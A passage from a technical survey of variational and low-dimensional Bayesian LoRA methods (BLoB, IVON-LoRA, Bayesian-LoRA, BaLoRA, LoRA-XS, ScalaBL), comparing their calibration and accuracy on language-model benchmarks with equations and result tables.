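Laplace-LoRA, SWAG and TFB add a spread around weights that come from ordinary training. If those weights are badly overconfident, the spread has to compensate. Variational inference instead learns the centre and the spread together, so the uncertainty influences which weights are learned.

### The evidence lower bound

One picks a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and looks for the member $q(\theta)$ closest to the posterior. The posterior itself is unknown, but every $q$ satisfies

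$$\log p(\mathcal{D}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\Vert\, p(\theta)\big)}_{\text{evidence lower bound}} + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\Vert\, p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})\big).$$

The left-hand side doesn't depend on $q$, so any increase in the evidence lower bound (ELBO) brings $q$ closer to the posterior by the same amount. Computing the bound requires only the likelihood and the prior. Its first term is higher when samples from $q$ explain the data well, and its second lowers the bound when $q$ is far from the prior.

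Take a single weight with prior precision $\lambda$ and a quadratic training loss of curvature $h$. If $q$ is a Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, the part of the negative bound that depends on $s$ is

$$\tfrac12 (h + \lambda)\,s^2 - \log s,$$

which is smallest at $s^2 = 1/(h+\lambda)$. This is the exact posterior variance, and the Laplace approximation gives it too.

With more than one weight, the quality of the approximation depends on the variational family. Most variational methods for adapters use independent Gaussians because storing covariances takes too much memory. In the two-weight example, the best independent Gaussians each have a variance of $1/H_{11} = 0.5$, the same as when the other weight was frozen, although the true variance is 2.63. The predictive variance is then 1 at both (1, 1) and (1, −1), while the full posterior gives 0.53 and 10. Independent Gaussians can therefore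 lose most of the uncertainty in poorly determined directions, even when every weight is treated as random.

Training requires the gradient of an average over $q$ with respect to $q$'s own mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The reparameterisation trick writes each sample as $\theta = m + s\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise that doesn't depend on $m$ or $s$, so ordinary backpropagation gives gradients for both. If the loss is $\theta^2$, for instance, the gradient with respect to $s$ is $2(m + s\varepsilon)\varepsilon$. This averages to $2s$, which matches the derivative of the average loss, $m^2 + s^2$.

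### BLoB: noise on one of the two factors

*BLoB* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) applies this to LoRA. Each entry of $A$ has its own Gaussian with a learned mean $M_{kj}$ and standard deviation $\Omega_{kj}$. Training adjusts the matrix $B$ as usual, with no distribution over it. Each training step draws a noise matrix $E$, forms $A = M + \Omega \circ E$ (where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry), runs the model with $W_0 + BA$, and updates $M$, $\Omega$ and $B$.

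Since $B$ is fixed within each step, the update is linear in $A$ and therefore exactly Gaussian. Its covariance is

$$(I \otimes B)\,\operatorname{diag}\big(\operatorname{vec}(\Omega)^2\big)\,(I \otimes B^\top).$$

Different columns of the update are independent, and each column varies only within the column space of $B$. For example, suppose the rank is 1, $B$ has the entries 2 and 1, and an entry of $A$ has a standard deviation of 0.1. The two weights in that column then have standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1 and always vary together, so the first minus twice the second never changes. The covariance is therefore degenerate, with no spread in most directions. BLoB adds noise in the same directions as TFB but learns a separate noise level for each entry of $A$.

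The bound requires a divergence between $q$ and the prior over the full weight matrix. Wang and colleagues prove that it equals the divergence over $A$ alone, which up to a constant is

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(\lVert M \rVert^2 + \lVert \Omega \rVert^2\big) - \sum_{k,j} \log \Omega_{kj}.$$

The divergence between the posterior and the prior is the same over $W$ as over $A$ under two conditions. First, the prior over $W$ must be the distribution obtained by drawing $A$ from its Gaussian prior, multiplying by the current $B$ and adding $W_0$. Second, $B$ must have full column rank, so that different values of $A$ give different weights and no information is lost in going from $A$ to $W$. The second condition fails at the first step, when $B$ is zero.

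The first condition means that the prior over the weights depends on $B$, which comes from the data. In a scalar adapter with $\lambda = 1$, if $b = 2$ and $a$ has mean 3 and standard deviation 0.1, the product has mean 6 and standard deviation 0.2. The product has the same distribution if $b = 6$ and $a$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.033. But the divergence falls from 6.3 to 3.4, because the larger $b$ widens the prior on the product from a standard deviation of 2 to 6. Training can therefore widen the prior to suit the data without any penalty on $b$.

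The theorem makes the calculation manageable, but it doesn't show that $q$ is close to a posterior under an ordinary prior on all the weights. Under such a prior the divergence would be infinite, as it was for TFB.

### Why only A is random

LoRA training starts with $B = 0$, so noise in $A$ does not change the model's output at first. If $B$ were also noisy, the initial update would be a product of two noise terms. This product would average to zero, but individual samples would disturb the pretrained model, and estimating the gradient reliably would require an impractical number of samples.

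When Wang and colleagues gave both matrices the same initial noise, training failed with invalid numerical values on all six of their datasets. A version with much smaller noise on $B$ trained successfully and had slightly higher average accuracy than BLoB (78.2% against 77.6%), but its NLL was worse (0.59 against 0.53) and it needed twice as much extra memory. The reasons for keeping $B$ deterministic are therefore stability and memory use, and nothing in the data suggests that $B$ is known more precisely than $A$.

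BLoB also departs from the plain bound by giving the divergence little weight at first and more later, so that the adapter fits the data before the penalty becomes strong. It sets $\Omega_{kj} = G_{kj}^2$ and trains $G$, whereas earlier methods used the function $\log(1 + e^\rho)$, which makes small standard deviations grow slowly. In a test with the divergence alone, a standard deviation starting at 0.01 took nearly 100,000 steps to reach the prior's value of 1 with that function, compared with about 5,000 with the square.

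Fine-tuning usually stops long before 100,000 steps, so these choices help determine how wide the learned distribution becomes. The following are averages over the six datasets in the Laplace-LoRA table, using LLaMA2-7B and 5,000 training steps. ECE is in percentage points:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 77.7% | 18.1 | 1.53 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 76.8% | 11.8 | 0.65 |
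| Earlier variational method, Gaussians on $A$ | 75.6% | 15.2 | 1.06 |
| BLoB, posterior mean only | 78.7% | 12.1 | 0.69 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 77.6% | 5.1 | 0.53 |

The earlier method, Bayes by Backprop, also puts independent Gaussians on $A$ alone, yet its NLL was twice BLoB's. Most of that difference must come from the optimisation, because the two methods search the same family of distributions.

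These results date from 2024, and BLoB's improvement on the small Winogrande set was smaller in the newer Qwen3 tests by Samplawski and colleagues.

BLoB added 10–18% to training time and 2–13% to memory use. Its predictions with ten samples took 193 seconds on Winogrande, compared with 17 for standard LoRA and 311 for Laplace-LoRA, which also used three times as much memory.

### IVON-LoRA: variances from the optimiser

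Optimisers such as AdamW, the standard choice for fine-tuning, keep a running number for each parameter to adapt its step size. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning*, replaced AdamW with an optimiser called IVON, in which this number estimates the curvature of the loss. The variances then follow almost for free:

$$v_i = \frac{1}{N_{\text{eff}}\,(h_i + \delta)},$$

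where $h_i$ is the curvature of the average loss per example, $\delta$ is the weight decay and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is an effective number of training examples. If $N_{\text{eff}}$ equals the true number, this is a diagonal version of the Laplace formula, with $N_{\text{eff}}\,\delta$ as the prior precision. The difference is that IVON averages the curvature over samples from $q$ and updates it throughout training.

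IVON estimates curvature by computing gradients at randomly perturbed weights. Suppose the loss is $2\theta^2$, which has curvature 4, and the current mean of $\theta$ is 1. The gradient is 4.4 at $\theta = 1.1$ and 3.6 at $\theta = 0.9$. Multiplying each gradient by its displacement gives 0.44 and −0.36, which average to 0.04. Dividing by the variance of the displacement, 0.01, recovers the curvature of 4. In practice one random perturbation per step is enough, because IVON averages the estimates over many steps.

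Both $A$ and $B$ are random in IVON-LoRA. Sampling and the optimiser step took 1.5 milliseconds, while the rest of a training step took 167, so the overhead is under 1%. Cong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the same six datasets, again for 5,000 steps:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate (AdamW) | 79.5% | 18.7 | 1.74 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 79.2% | 8.2 | 0.55 |
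| BLoB, posterior mean only | 80.1% | 10.9 | 0.65 |
| BLoB, ten samples | 78.4% | 5.4 | 0.52 |
| IVON-LoRA, posterior mean only | 80.8% | 13.3 | 0.80 |
| IVON-LoRA, ten samples | 80.7% | 10.1 | 0.65 |

IVON-LoRA had the best accuracy, and sampling hardly reduced it. But its calibration was clearly worse than that of BLoB or Laplace-LoRA. On the small Winogrande set, its NLL was 1.04 even with sampling, which is worse than always giving each of the two answers a probability of 50%.

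The value of $N_{\text{eff}}$ probably explains much of this. Cong and colleagues set it to 500,000 for the three smallest datasets and to a million for the others. For the 640 Winogrande sentences, this counts each example about 780 times and makes the standard deviation about 28 times smaller in directions that the data determine. They describe such a "colder" posterior as a way to stabilise training, but it makes the reported variances far too small to be the posterior variances for 640 sentences.

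For the IVON-LoRA results in the table, Cong and colleagues also pruned the adapter after training by setting the 10% of its parameters with the largest variances to zero. Pruning a small fraction this way noticeably improved calibration with little effect on accuracy, and it worked better than pruning parameters at random.

### Bayesian-LoRA: a small matrix that controls each factor

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Exact calculations with one become very slow on large datasets, so sparse versions summarise the function by a few inducing variables and treat the rest as Gaussian given those variables. Lin and colleagues apply the same idea to weights. A small inducing matrix $U$ determines the average of a much larger matrix. For the factor $A$,

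$$A \mid U \;\sim\; \mathcal{N}\big(T_r U T_c,\; s^2 \Sigma_A\big),$$

with learned projections $T_r$ and $T_c$, a prior covariance $\Sigma_A$ and a learned noise scale $s$. The factor $B$ has its own inducing matrix and projections. In the main experiments each inducing matrix is 9 by 9, so 81 numbers control a factor with tens of thousands of entries.

The product $T_r U T_c$ has the same form as a core matrix between two projections, and this resemblance to LoRA motivated the method. Lin and colleagues call the resemblance a structural isomorphism but stress that the two aren't algebraically equivalent. Unlike the core-matrix methods, Bayesian-LoRA learns its projections and uses the construction for $A$ and $B$ separately, so the update is still a product of two random matrices.

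A Gaussian on $U$ might be too simple, so the method passes each Gaussian sample through a normalising flow, a learned invertible function whose effect on the probability density is easy to compute. The divergence from the prior then has one part for $U$, which training estimates from samples, and another for the extra noise, which has an exact formula:

$$\tfrac12\,(s^2 - 1 - 2\log s) \quad \text{per entry of } A \text{ and } B.$$

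This is zero at $s = 1$, where the noise matches the prior's, so the penalty always pushes $s$ up towards 1. However, the settings for the commonsense experiments cap $s$ at 0.03, which limits the extra variance to 0.09% of its prior value regardless of the data. They also cap the standard deviation on the inducing side at 0.1. As with IVON-LoRA, the width of the distribution depends partly on settings chosen in advance.

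If the distribution over each $U$ shrinks to a point and $s$ goes to zero, every sample gives the same $A$ and $B$, and the method reduces to a deterministic LoRA update. Lin and colleagues tested this limit on OpenBookQA with LLaMA2-7B by making the noise almost zero and removing the flow. Because this changes two things at once, it helps to add their separate result for normal noise without a flow:

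| Version | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LoRA | 77.7% | 9.8 | 0.71 |
| Almost no noise, no flow | 77.8% | 9.8 | 0.70 |
| Learned noise, no flow | 79.0% | 5.8 | 0.58 |
| Learned noise and flow | 81.6% | 5.7 | 0.49 |

The near-deterministic version matches standard LoRA, as the theory predicts. The noise accounted for nearly all the improvement in ECE, and the flow for about two-thirds of the gain in accuracy. The flow changes the average weights as well as the shape of the distribution, so its contribution may have little to do with uncertainty.

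Averaged over the six datasets, Bayesian-LoRA had an accuracy of 78.0%, an ECE of 5.0 and an NLL of 0.56. Temperature scaling an ordinary adapter gave 75.7%, 6.4 and 0.60. BLoB's figures in the same comparison, 77.6%, 5.1 and 0.53, are identical to those in BLoB's own paper, so the two methods probably didn't share a training setup. Lin and colleagues also trained with label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence on its own by lowering the target probability of the correct answer slightly below 1. If the near-deterministic version used label smoothing too, it is unlikely to explain the OpenBookQA gain, since that version's ECE was still 9.8.

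On the small Winogrande set, Bayesian-LoRA had the lowest ECE of the nine methods, 4.9, but its NLL of 0.79 was worse than if it had always assigned 50% to each answer. A few very confident mistakes can cause this, because they raise NLL a lot but hardly change ECE.

The gains are smaller on newer models, which start out better calibrated. For Qwen3-14B on the ARC-Challenge science questions, ECE fell from 4.3 to 3.3 and NLL from 0.43 to 0.27, while accuracy stayed at about 91%. On OpenBookQA, ECE fell from 5.0 to 3.4.

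Bayesian-LoRA took 1.23 times as long to train as standard LoRA and used almost the same amount of memory. Predictions from four samples took 2.8 times as long as a single prediction.

### Input-dependent noise and random masks

Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026), in *BaLoRA*, also make only $A$ random, but the amount of noise depends on the input. An entry $a$ of the matrix becomes

$$a + \sqrt{\alpha(x)}\;|a|\;\varepsilon,$$

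where a small network computes $\alpha(x)$ from the input $x$. The noise in each entry is proportional to the entry's own size, so a single number sets the overall noise level for the whole matrix.

A posterior over weights depends on the training data and is the same for every input. BaLoRA's distribution changes with the input, so it is closer to a learned noise model than to an approximation of a posterior.

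Its prior is unusual too. For each entry it has mean zero and variance $\rho a^2$, where $\rho = p/(1-p)$ for a chosen dropout rate $p$. The weight then cancels from the divergence:

$$\frac12\Big(\frac{\alpha + 1}{\rho} - 1 + \log\frac{\rho}{\alpha}\Big).$$

The penalty is smallest at $\alpha = \rho$. With $p = 0.1$, the penalty alone would set the noise to a third of each weight's size. It never pulls the weights towards zero, because the prior widens as they grow. Any improvement in the average weights must therefore come from training under noise.

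Coscia and colleagues report that BaLoRA was more accurate than standard LoRA with the same initialisation and dropout rate. Across eight commonsense tests, it averaged 84.7% compared with 80.8% for Llama-3-8B, and 79.8% compared with 77.6% for Llama-2-7B. In a materials-science task, predicting the band gaps of metal-organic frameworks, BaLoRA's uncertainty correlated more strongly with its errors than the disagreement within an ensemble of LoRA adapters did.

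DALorRA, also from 2026, randomises even less. It applies random masks to the rank components, so each sampled update is $BDA$, where $D$ is a random diagonal matrix. Once training has fixed $B$ and $A$, the samples vary in at most $r$ directions per weight matrix, or eight at rank 8. ScalaBL also restricts its distribution to very few dimensions.

### Posterior inference or regularisation?

Noise during training changes the weights that the optimiser finds. If parameter $i$ has variance $s_i^2$ and the loss has curvature $h_i$ in its direction, the average loss is approximately

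$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ell(\theta)] \approx \ell(m) + \tfrac12 \sum_i h_i s_i^2.$$

The extra term favours weights whose predictions change little under the noise. On a yes-or-no question, a logit of 3 for the correct answer gives a loss of 0.05. If noise turns that logit into 0 or 6 with equal probability, the average loss is 0.35. Training can therefore lower the loss by reducing the effect of the noise, whereas without noise it can do so only by making the model more confident.

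Predicting with the posterior mean keeps this benefit without sampling. In Wang and colleagues' LLaMA2-7B results, BLoB's mean alone achieved 84% of the improvement in NLL over the point estimate and 46% of the improvement in ECE. In Cong and colleagues' tests, the shares were 89% and 59% for BLoB, and 86% and 63% for IVON-LoRA. So most of the NLL gain doesn't require a posterior at prediction time, though sampling contributed about half of the calibration gain. For BLoB, sampling also lowered accuracy by one to two points.

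A shorter training schedule can achieve part of the improvement without any noise. The point estimates above were trained for 5,000 steps, which in the BLoB experiments means about 31 passes through the 640 Winogrande sentences. When Wang and colleagues trained for five passes instead, at a higher learning rate, the point estimate's NLL fell from 3.17 to 0.82, and its accuracy stayed at about 69%. BLoB's NLL was still lower, at 0.65, but most of its apparent advantage on this dataset came from comparing it with an overtrained adapter.

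Penalising large weights may account for some of the rest. The divergence term in BLoB's objective pulls the mean of $A$ towards zero. The MAP baseline also penalises large weights, but its weight decay of 0.00001 is too weak to test this explanation. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues found that training with a well-chosen prior made even a point estimate well calibrated.

Lin and colleagues argue that Bayesian-LoRA's gains come from the structure of the posterior, because dropout also injects noise and helps much less. On LLaMA2-7B, dropout lowered the average ECE only from 18.0 to 17.3, whereas Bayesian-LoRA reached 5.0. This shows that the choice of noise matters, but not whether its structure or its size made the difference, because the comparison didn't match the two methods for how strongly the noise affected the predictions. Shi and colleagues varied the structure by replacing BLoB's learned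 variances with uniform noise of a tuned size, and the resulting model was well calibrated.

Calibration of IVON-LoRA improved when Cong and colleagues pruned the parameters with the largest posterior variances, which is also evidence against taking the learned variances literally. If the variances were accurate, these would be the parameters that the data constrain least, and epistemic uncertainty should come from them. Cong and colleagues suggest that sampling such parameters can disrupt the model. This would be consistent with the earlier finding that a Gaussian around one pair of LoRA factors can include parameter values that no longer fit the training data.

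The posterior mean may be a sensible compromise for a user who needs only good probabilities on familiar questions, since it takes one run of the model and is often more accurate. But it is a single set of weights, so it can't show which questions another plausible adapter would answer differently.

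## How few dimensions can the posterior have before its uncertainty degrades?

Several of the methods described so far worked about as well with simple noise as with carefully fitted noise, so a much smaller posterior might be enough. The most direct test fixes the possible directions of the update in advance and makes only a small matrix random. Dubovik and colleagues write the update as

$$\Delta W = P R Q,$$

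where $P$ is $n_{\text{out}} \times r$, $Q$ is $r \times n_{\text{in}}$ and the core matrix $R$ is $r \times r$. They compute $P$ and $Q$ once, before training, so each weight matrix has only $r^2$ trainable numbers (64 at $r = 8$).

If the entries of $R$ have covariance $\Sigma_R$, the covariance of the update is

$$\Sigma_{\Delta W} = (Q^\top \otimes P)\, \Sigma_R\, (Q^\top \otimes P)^\top,$$

which has rank $r^2$ at most. Take $r = 1$, with 2 and 1 as the entries of $P$ and 1 and 3 as the entries of $Q$. The update is then

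$$\Delta W = R \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 6 \\ 1 & 3 \end{bmatrix}.$$

If $R$ has a standard deviation of 0.1, the four weights have standard deviations of 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the value of any one weight determines the other three.

Fixing the projections removes two difficulties of LoRA. First, the update is linear in $R$, so a Gaussian over $R$ gives an exact Gaussian over the update. Second, if $P$ and $Q$ have full rank, no two core matrices give the same update, so there are no equivalent factors.

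The disadvantage is that $R$ has no effect on the predictions for many inputs, so those inputs provide no information about it. The update changes the network's output by about $(P^\top u)^\top R\,(Q h)$, where $h$ is the vector of activations entering the layer and $u$ is the gradient at the layer's output. When $h$ has no component along the rows of $Q$, this change is zero for every $R$, and the layer adds no variance to the prediction.

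Dubovik and colleagues test three versions. L-LoRA-XS fits a Laplace approximation to $R$, and B-LoRA-XS fits SWAG to it. Both keep $P$ and $Q$ frozen. L-LoRA-S first trains $P$, $Q$ and $R$ together, then fits a Laplace approximation to $R$ alone. The comparison with L-LoRA-S is useful because freezing $P$ and $Q$ restricts both what the adapter can learn and the uncertainty it can represent.

### Four ways to choose the directions

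The default projections come from the truncated singular value decomposition (SVD) of the pretrained matrix, $W_0 \approx U_r S_r V_r^\top$, which keeps only the $r$ largest singular values $s_i$. Setting $P = U_r S_r$ and $Q = V_r^\top$ gives

$$\Delta W = \sum_{i,j} s_i R_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top.$$

If $R_{ii} = 0.1$, the $i$-th component of $W_0$ becomes 10% stronger. An off-diagonal entry $R_{ij}$ maps the input direction of component $j$ to the output direction of component $i$. Fine-tuning can therefore rescale and recombine the strongest components of the pretrained matrix, but it can't make the layer respond to a new input direction. The prior also depends on $W_0$. If the entries of $R$ have variance $1/\lambda$, the coefficient of $u_i v_j^\top$ has variance $s_i^2/\lambda$, so the prior is widest along the strongest output directions.

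Plain SVD ignores the size of the inputs. Suppose $W_0$ multiplies one input, typically 0.1, by 3 and another, typically 2, by 1. They contribute about 0.3 and 2 to the output. With $r = 1$, plain SVD keeps the first component because its weight is larger. Whitened SVD minimises the average error in the layer's output over the task's training inputs, so it keeps the second. This takes some extra computation on the training data to get the covariance of the activations.

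The other two options are more generic. The first uses the discrete cosine transform to represent the matrix as a sum of waves, then keeps the $r$ row frequencies and $r$ column frequencies with the most energy. Weight matrices aren't smooth, so Dubovik and colleagues first sort the rows and columns by size. The second option projects onto $r$ random perpendicular directions. At $r = 8$, this retains on average only 8/4096, or 0.2%, of the squared length of a 4096-dimensional activation vector.

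### A richer covariance doesn't rescue poor directions

On RoBERTa-large, random projections failed at low rank. On CoLA, a task of judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, L-LoRA-XS with SVD reached 84.6% accuracy and an NLL of 0.378 at $r = 8$. With random projections, it reached only 70.6%, and its NLL of 0.692 was about the same as assigning each label a probability of 50%. Doubling the rank to 16 raised accuracy with random projections to 78.3%, still below SVD at rank 8.

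Those figures use a diagonal covariance, which treats the entries of $R$ as independent. Dubovik and colleagues also tried a Kronecker-factored covariance, which allows correlations. With random projections, accuracy stayed at 70.6% and the NLL at 0.697.

The results were similar for LLaMA2-7B, a model from 2023. These are for ARC-Easy at $r = 64$, with ECE in percentage points, as in the rest of this section:

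| Projection | Accuracy | ECE, diagonal | ECE, Kronecker | NLL, diagonal | NLL, Kronecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitened SVD | 83.4% | 13.0 | 8.9 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| SVD | 82.0% | 13.3 | 7.4 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Cosine | 40.7% | 7.4 | 7.7 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| Random | 40.4% | 11.7 | 13.5 | 1.28 | 1.28 |

Allowing correlations clearly improved calibration with the two SVD projections, but not with the others. With a diagonal covariance, the cosine version had a much lower ECE than the SVD version even though it answered only half as many questions correctly. Its NLL was close to the 1.39 that guessing among four options would give, so it had learned little and was not very confident.

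The choice of directions may not fully explain why the random and cosine adapters did worse. Dubovik and colleagues scale the projections by the corresponding part of $W_0$, and random directions capture much less of $W_0$ than its leading singular vectors do. Even for a 4096-by-4096 matrix of pure noise, the same change in $R$ at $r = 64$ moves the weights about 15 times less with random projections than with SVD. They list one learning rate per dataset, so the random and cosine adapters may have trained too slowly.

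Random projections did well on two smaller RoBERTa tasks. On RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, they reached 88.1% at $r = 16$, compared with 87.4% for SVD. But for both tasks, the adapters started from weights already fine-tuned on MNLI, a much larger dataset of the same kind as RTE, so they probably had less to learn.

Mixing two kinds of projection didn't help either. On CoLA at $r = 8$, taking half the directions from SVD and half from whitened SVD lowered accuracy to 69.1%. The two sets overlap heavily, so the combination has fewer distinct directions than either set alone.

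### How many correlations are necessary?

SWAG's covariance combines a diagonal part with a part of rank $k$. The diagonal part gives every entry of $R$ independent variance, so a posterior with a "rank-2 covariance" has more than two dimensions. The rank $k$ limits only how many patterns of correlation the covariance can represent.

Dubovik and colleagues report that B-LoRA-XS needs only $k = 2$ to 5, whereas ordinary LoRA with SWAG gets worse as $k$ falls. Their CoLA results are:

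| $k$ | LoRA ($r = 8$), ECE | LoRA, NLL | B-LoRA-XS ($r = 16$), ECE | B-LoRA-XS, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | 0.77 | 6.8 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 0.38 | 4.7 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 5.1 | 0.36 | 3.8 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 0.35 | 4.6 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 0.36 | 5.1 | 0.36 |

B-LoRA-XS is less sensitive to $k$ than LoRA, but most of the difference is at $k = 0$ and $k = 2$. By $k = 5$, LoRA has nearly its best NLL too. On the paraphrase task MRPC, LoRA has its lowest ECE and NLL at $k = 5$. The evidence supports a modest advantage for the SVD directions, but it doesn't show that ordinary LoRA needs high-rank covariances.

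The results at $k = 0$ also exaggerate the importance of correlations. SWAG averages a diagonal covariance and a rank-$k$ covariance, so removing the rank-$k$ part without rescaling the diagonal also reduces the total variance. Some of the lost calibration may come from too little noise rather than from losing the correlations.

B-LoRA-XS needs much less storage than SWAG on LoRA adapters. For RoBERTa-large at rank 8 and $k = 10$, B-LoRA-XS stores 74,000 numbers and SWAG on LoRA stores 9.4 million.

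### Does calibration survive compression?

At $r = 2$, L-LoRA-XS has only four random variables per weight matrix, or 384 in all of RoBERTa-large. Its ECE is about the same as at $r = 25$, but its accuracy is lower, so ECE alone does not show what is lost. On CoLA, ECE was 3.4 at $r = 2$ and 3.8 at $r = 25$, while accuracy was 80.9% and 86.3%. On RTE, ECE was 6.1 at $r = 2$ and 7.3 at $r = 25$, while accuracy was 62.1% and 88.4%.

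The same thing happens with LLaMA2-7B on the harder ARC-Challenge questions. The table counts the random dimensions in the whole model. Dubovik and colleagues' parameter counts imply that the XS versions adapt 224 weight matrices, so they have many dimensions in total even though each core matrix is small.

| Method | Random dimensions | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | 4.5 million | 65.3% | 7.4 | 0.88 |
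| L-LoRA-XS, $r = 100$ | 2.2 million | 63.1% | 9.6 | 0.98 |
| L-LoRA-XS, $r = 64$ | 0.9 million | 61.0% | 7.9 | 0.97 |
| L-LoRA-XS, $r = 32$ | 0.2 million | 53.6% | 6.0 | 1.09 |
| B-LoRA-XS, $r = 64$ | 0.9 million | 62.3% | 20.5 | 1.46 |
| B-LoRA-XS, $r = 32$ | 0.2 million | 54.2% | 24.6 | 1.53 |
| L-LoRA-S, four matrices per layer | 8,192 | 68.8% | 6.4 | 0.88 |
| L-LoRA-S, two matrices per layer | 4,096 | 65.4% | 10.0 | 0.99 |

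L-LoRA-XS at $r = 32$ has a lower ECE than Laplace-LoRA (6.0 against 7.4), so its confidence is closer to its accuracy. But its predictions are worse, with accuracy about 12 percentage points lower and a higher NLL (1.09 against 0.88).

Most of the accuracy loss comes from the frozen projections, because ordinary training in the same subspace reached only 52.2% before any posterior was fitted. When the projections were trained, L-LoRA-S reached 68.8% accuracy and matched Laplace-LoRA's NLL with a posterior of 8,192 dimensions. A small posterior can therefore give good probabilities if its directions suit the task.

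These comparisons with Laplace-LoRA are rough because Dubovik and colleagues copied its results from Yang and colleagues' paper, and because the methods adapt different weight matrices. Laplace-LoRA adapts the query and value matrices and the output layer, whereas the larger L-LoRA-S also adapts two other matrices in every layer. Before the Bayesian step, L-LoRA-S had an ECE of 27.1 and Laplace-LoRA had an ECE of 31.0.

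The smaller L-LoRA-S, which adapts only the query and value matrices, is the closest match to Laplace-LoRA. On the OpenBookQA science questions, L-LoRA-S and Laplace-LoRA started from nearly the same accuracy (79%) and ECE (16.5 and 16.1). Laplace-LoRA lowered the ECE to 6.4 and the NLL to 0.65, while L-LoRA-S reached only 10.1 and 0.77. But on ARC-Easy, L-LoRA-S had a slightly lower ECE and the same NLL. So reducing millions of random dimensions to about 4,000 may worsen calibration somewhat, but not consistently.

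Restricting the posterior to fewer dimensions might have degraded its uncertainty more if the prior had been fixed. Dubovik and colleagues refit $\lambda$ by maximising the marginal likelihood, and a smaller $\lambda$ can restore some of the variance that the restriction removes.

SWAG did much worse than the Laplace approximation in the same subspaces. On ARC-Challenge it left the ECE above 20 at both ranks, so the number of dimensions can't explain the failure. One likely cause is that Dubovik and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth of its earlier value while recording the weights, which would have shrunk SWAG's variance.

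The results also depend on when training stops. The main experiments fit the Laplace approximation after five passes through the data. When Dubovik and colleagues chose the stopping point separately for each dataset, the ECE of L-LoRA-XS at $r = 32$ fell from 6.0 to 4.3 on OpenBookQA. On ARC-Challenge, the ECE rose from 6.0 to 7.5 while accuracy increased only to 55.3%, although they say that all metrics improved.

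### ScalaBL: eight random numbers per matrix

*Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* goes further with a method called ScalaBL. It places a vector $s$ with $r$ entries between the two LoRA factors:

$$\Delta W = B \operatorname{diag}(s)\, A, \qquad s_i \sim \mathcal{N}(m_i, \omega_i^2).$$

This has the form of a core matrix whose off-diagonal entries are all zero, with $B$ and $A$ as projections. Unlike the XS methods, ScalaBL trains $B$ and $A$, along with the means $m_i$ and standard deviations $\omega_i$, by variational inference. The random vector can make each component of the update stronger or weaker but can't change its direction. With $b_i$ for the columns of $B$ and $a_i^\top$ for the rows of $A$, the layer contributes a predictive variance of about

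$$\sum_{i=1}^{r} \omega_i^2\, (u^\top b_i)^2\, (a_i^\top h)^2.$$

At $r = 8$, the update to a matrix varies in at most eight directions. Each adapted matrix needs 16 extra parameters: eight means and eight standard deviations. For Qwen2.5-7B, that adds up to 912 extra parameters and 456 random numbers. BLoB, which makes every entry of $A$ random, needs about 1.6 million extra parameters for the same model.

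The following are averages over the six datasets in the Laplace-LoRA table, again for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 87.9% | 10.1 | 0.88 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 86.6% | 15.5 | 0.47 |
| BLoB | 88.0% | 3.7 | 0.29 |
| ScalaBL | 87.6% | 4.0 | 0.30 |

With 456 random numbers, ScalaBL achieved 96% of BLoB's reduction in ECE. On ARC-Challenge with LLaMA2-7B, it reached an accuracy of 68.6%, an ECE of 9.8 and an NLL of 0.79. That NLL is better than any in the ARC-Challenge table above, although the comparison again combines results from different papers. Even so, it is strong evidence against the idea that good probabilities require a posterior with many dimensions.

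Some of these datasets are easy for a large pretrained model. On ARC-Challenge, Samplawski and colleagues found that fine-tuning a newer Qwen3 model raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%. Such a dataset can still show improvements in calibration, but it barely tests whether the adapter can learn. Winogrande is more demanding. When $A$ was frozen at random values in Qwen2.5-7B, ScalaBL's accuracy fell by less than a percentage point on ARC-Challenge but from 81.4% to 74.6% on the medium Winogrande set, where NLL rose from 0.40 to 0.53.

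ScalaBL fell further behind BLoB with Qwen2.5-32B. Averaged over the six datasets, it achieved 59% of BLoB's reduction in ECE. The whole gap comes from the 640-sentence Winogrande set, where ScalaBL had an ECE of 10.9 and an NLL of 0.65, compared with 7.5 and 0.44 for BLoB. A restricted posterior should matter most on a set this small, because many adapters remain plausible with so little data. But the point estimate was already well calibrated on most of the other datasets, leaving little to improve, and one dataset with three training runs is limited evidence.

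Modeling correlations among the eight numbers made calibration worse. On the small Winogrande set, switching from a diagonal to a full covariance raised the 7-billion-parameter model's ECE from 8.9 to 13.3 and its NLL from 0.51 to 0.67. Full-covariance Gaussians include the diagonal ones, so for fixed projections the best full-covariance Gaussian must be at least as close to the posterior as the best diagonal one. Either training failed to find it, or a closer approximation to this posterior gives worse probabilities.

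Using the same noise level for a whole component can also limit calibration. Doyle and colleagues, whose method learns noise this way, report higher accuracy than BLoB on almost all of their LLaMA2-7B tasks, but BLoB had better ECE and NLL.

The savings in computation are much smaller than the reduction in parameter count. ScalaBL used 22.8 GB of memory to train the 7-billion-parameter model, and BLoB used 23.5 GB. Their training times differed by about 1%, and prediction takes equally long with both methods.

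### Random strengths or random directions?

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Calibrated Adaptation*, make the directions of the components random too. Their Stiefel-Bayes Adapters use

$$\Delta W = U \operatorname{diag}(\sigma)\, V^\top,$$

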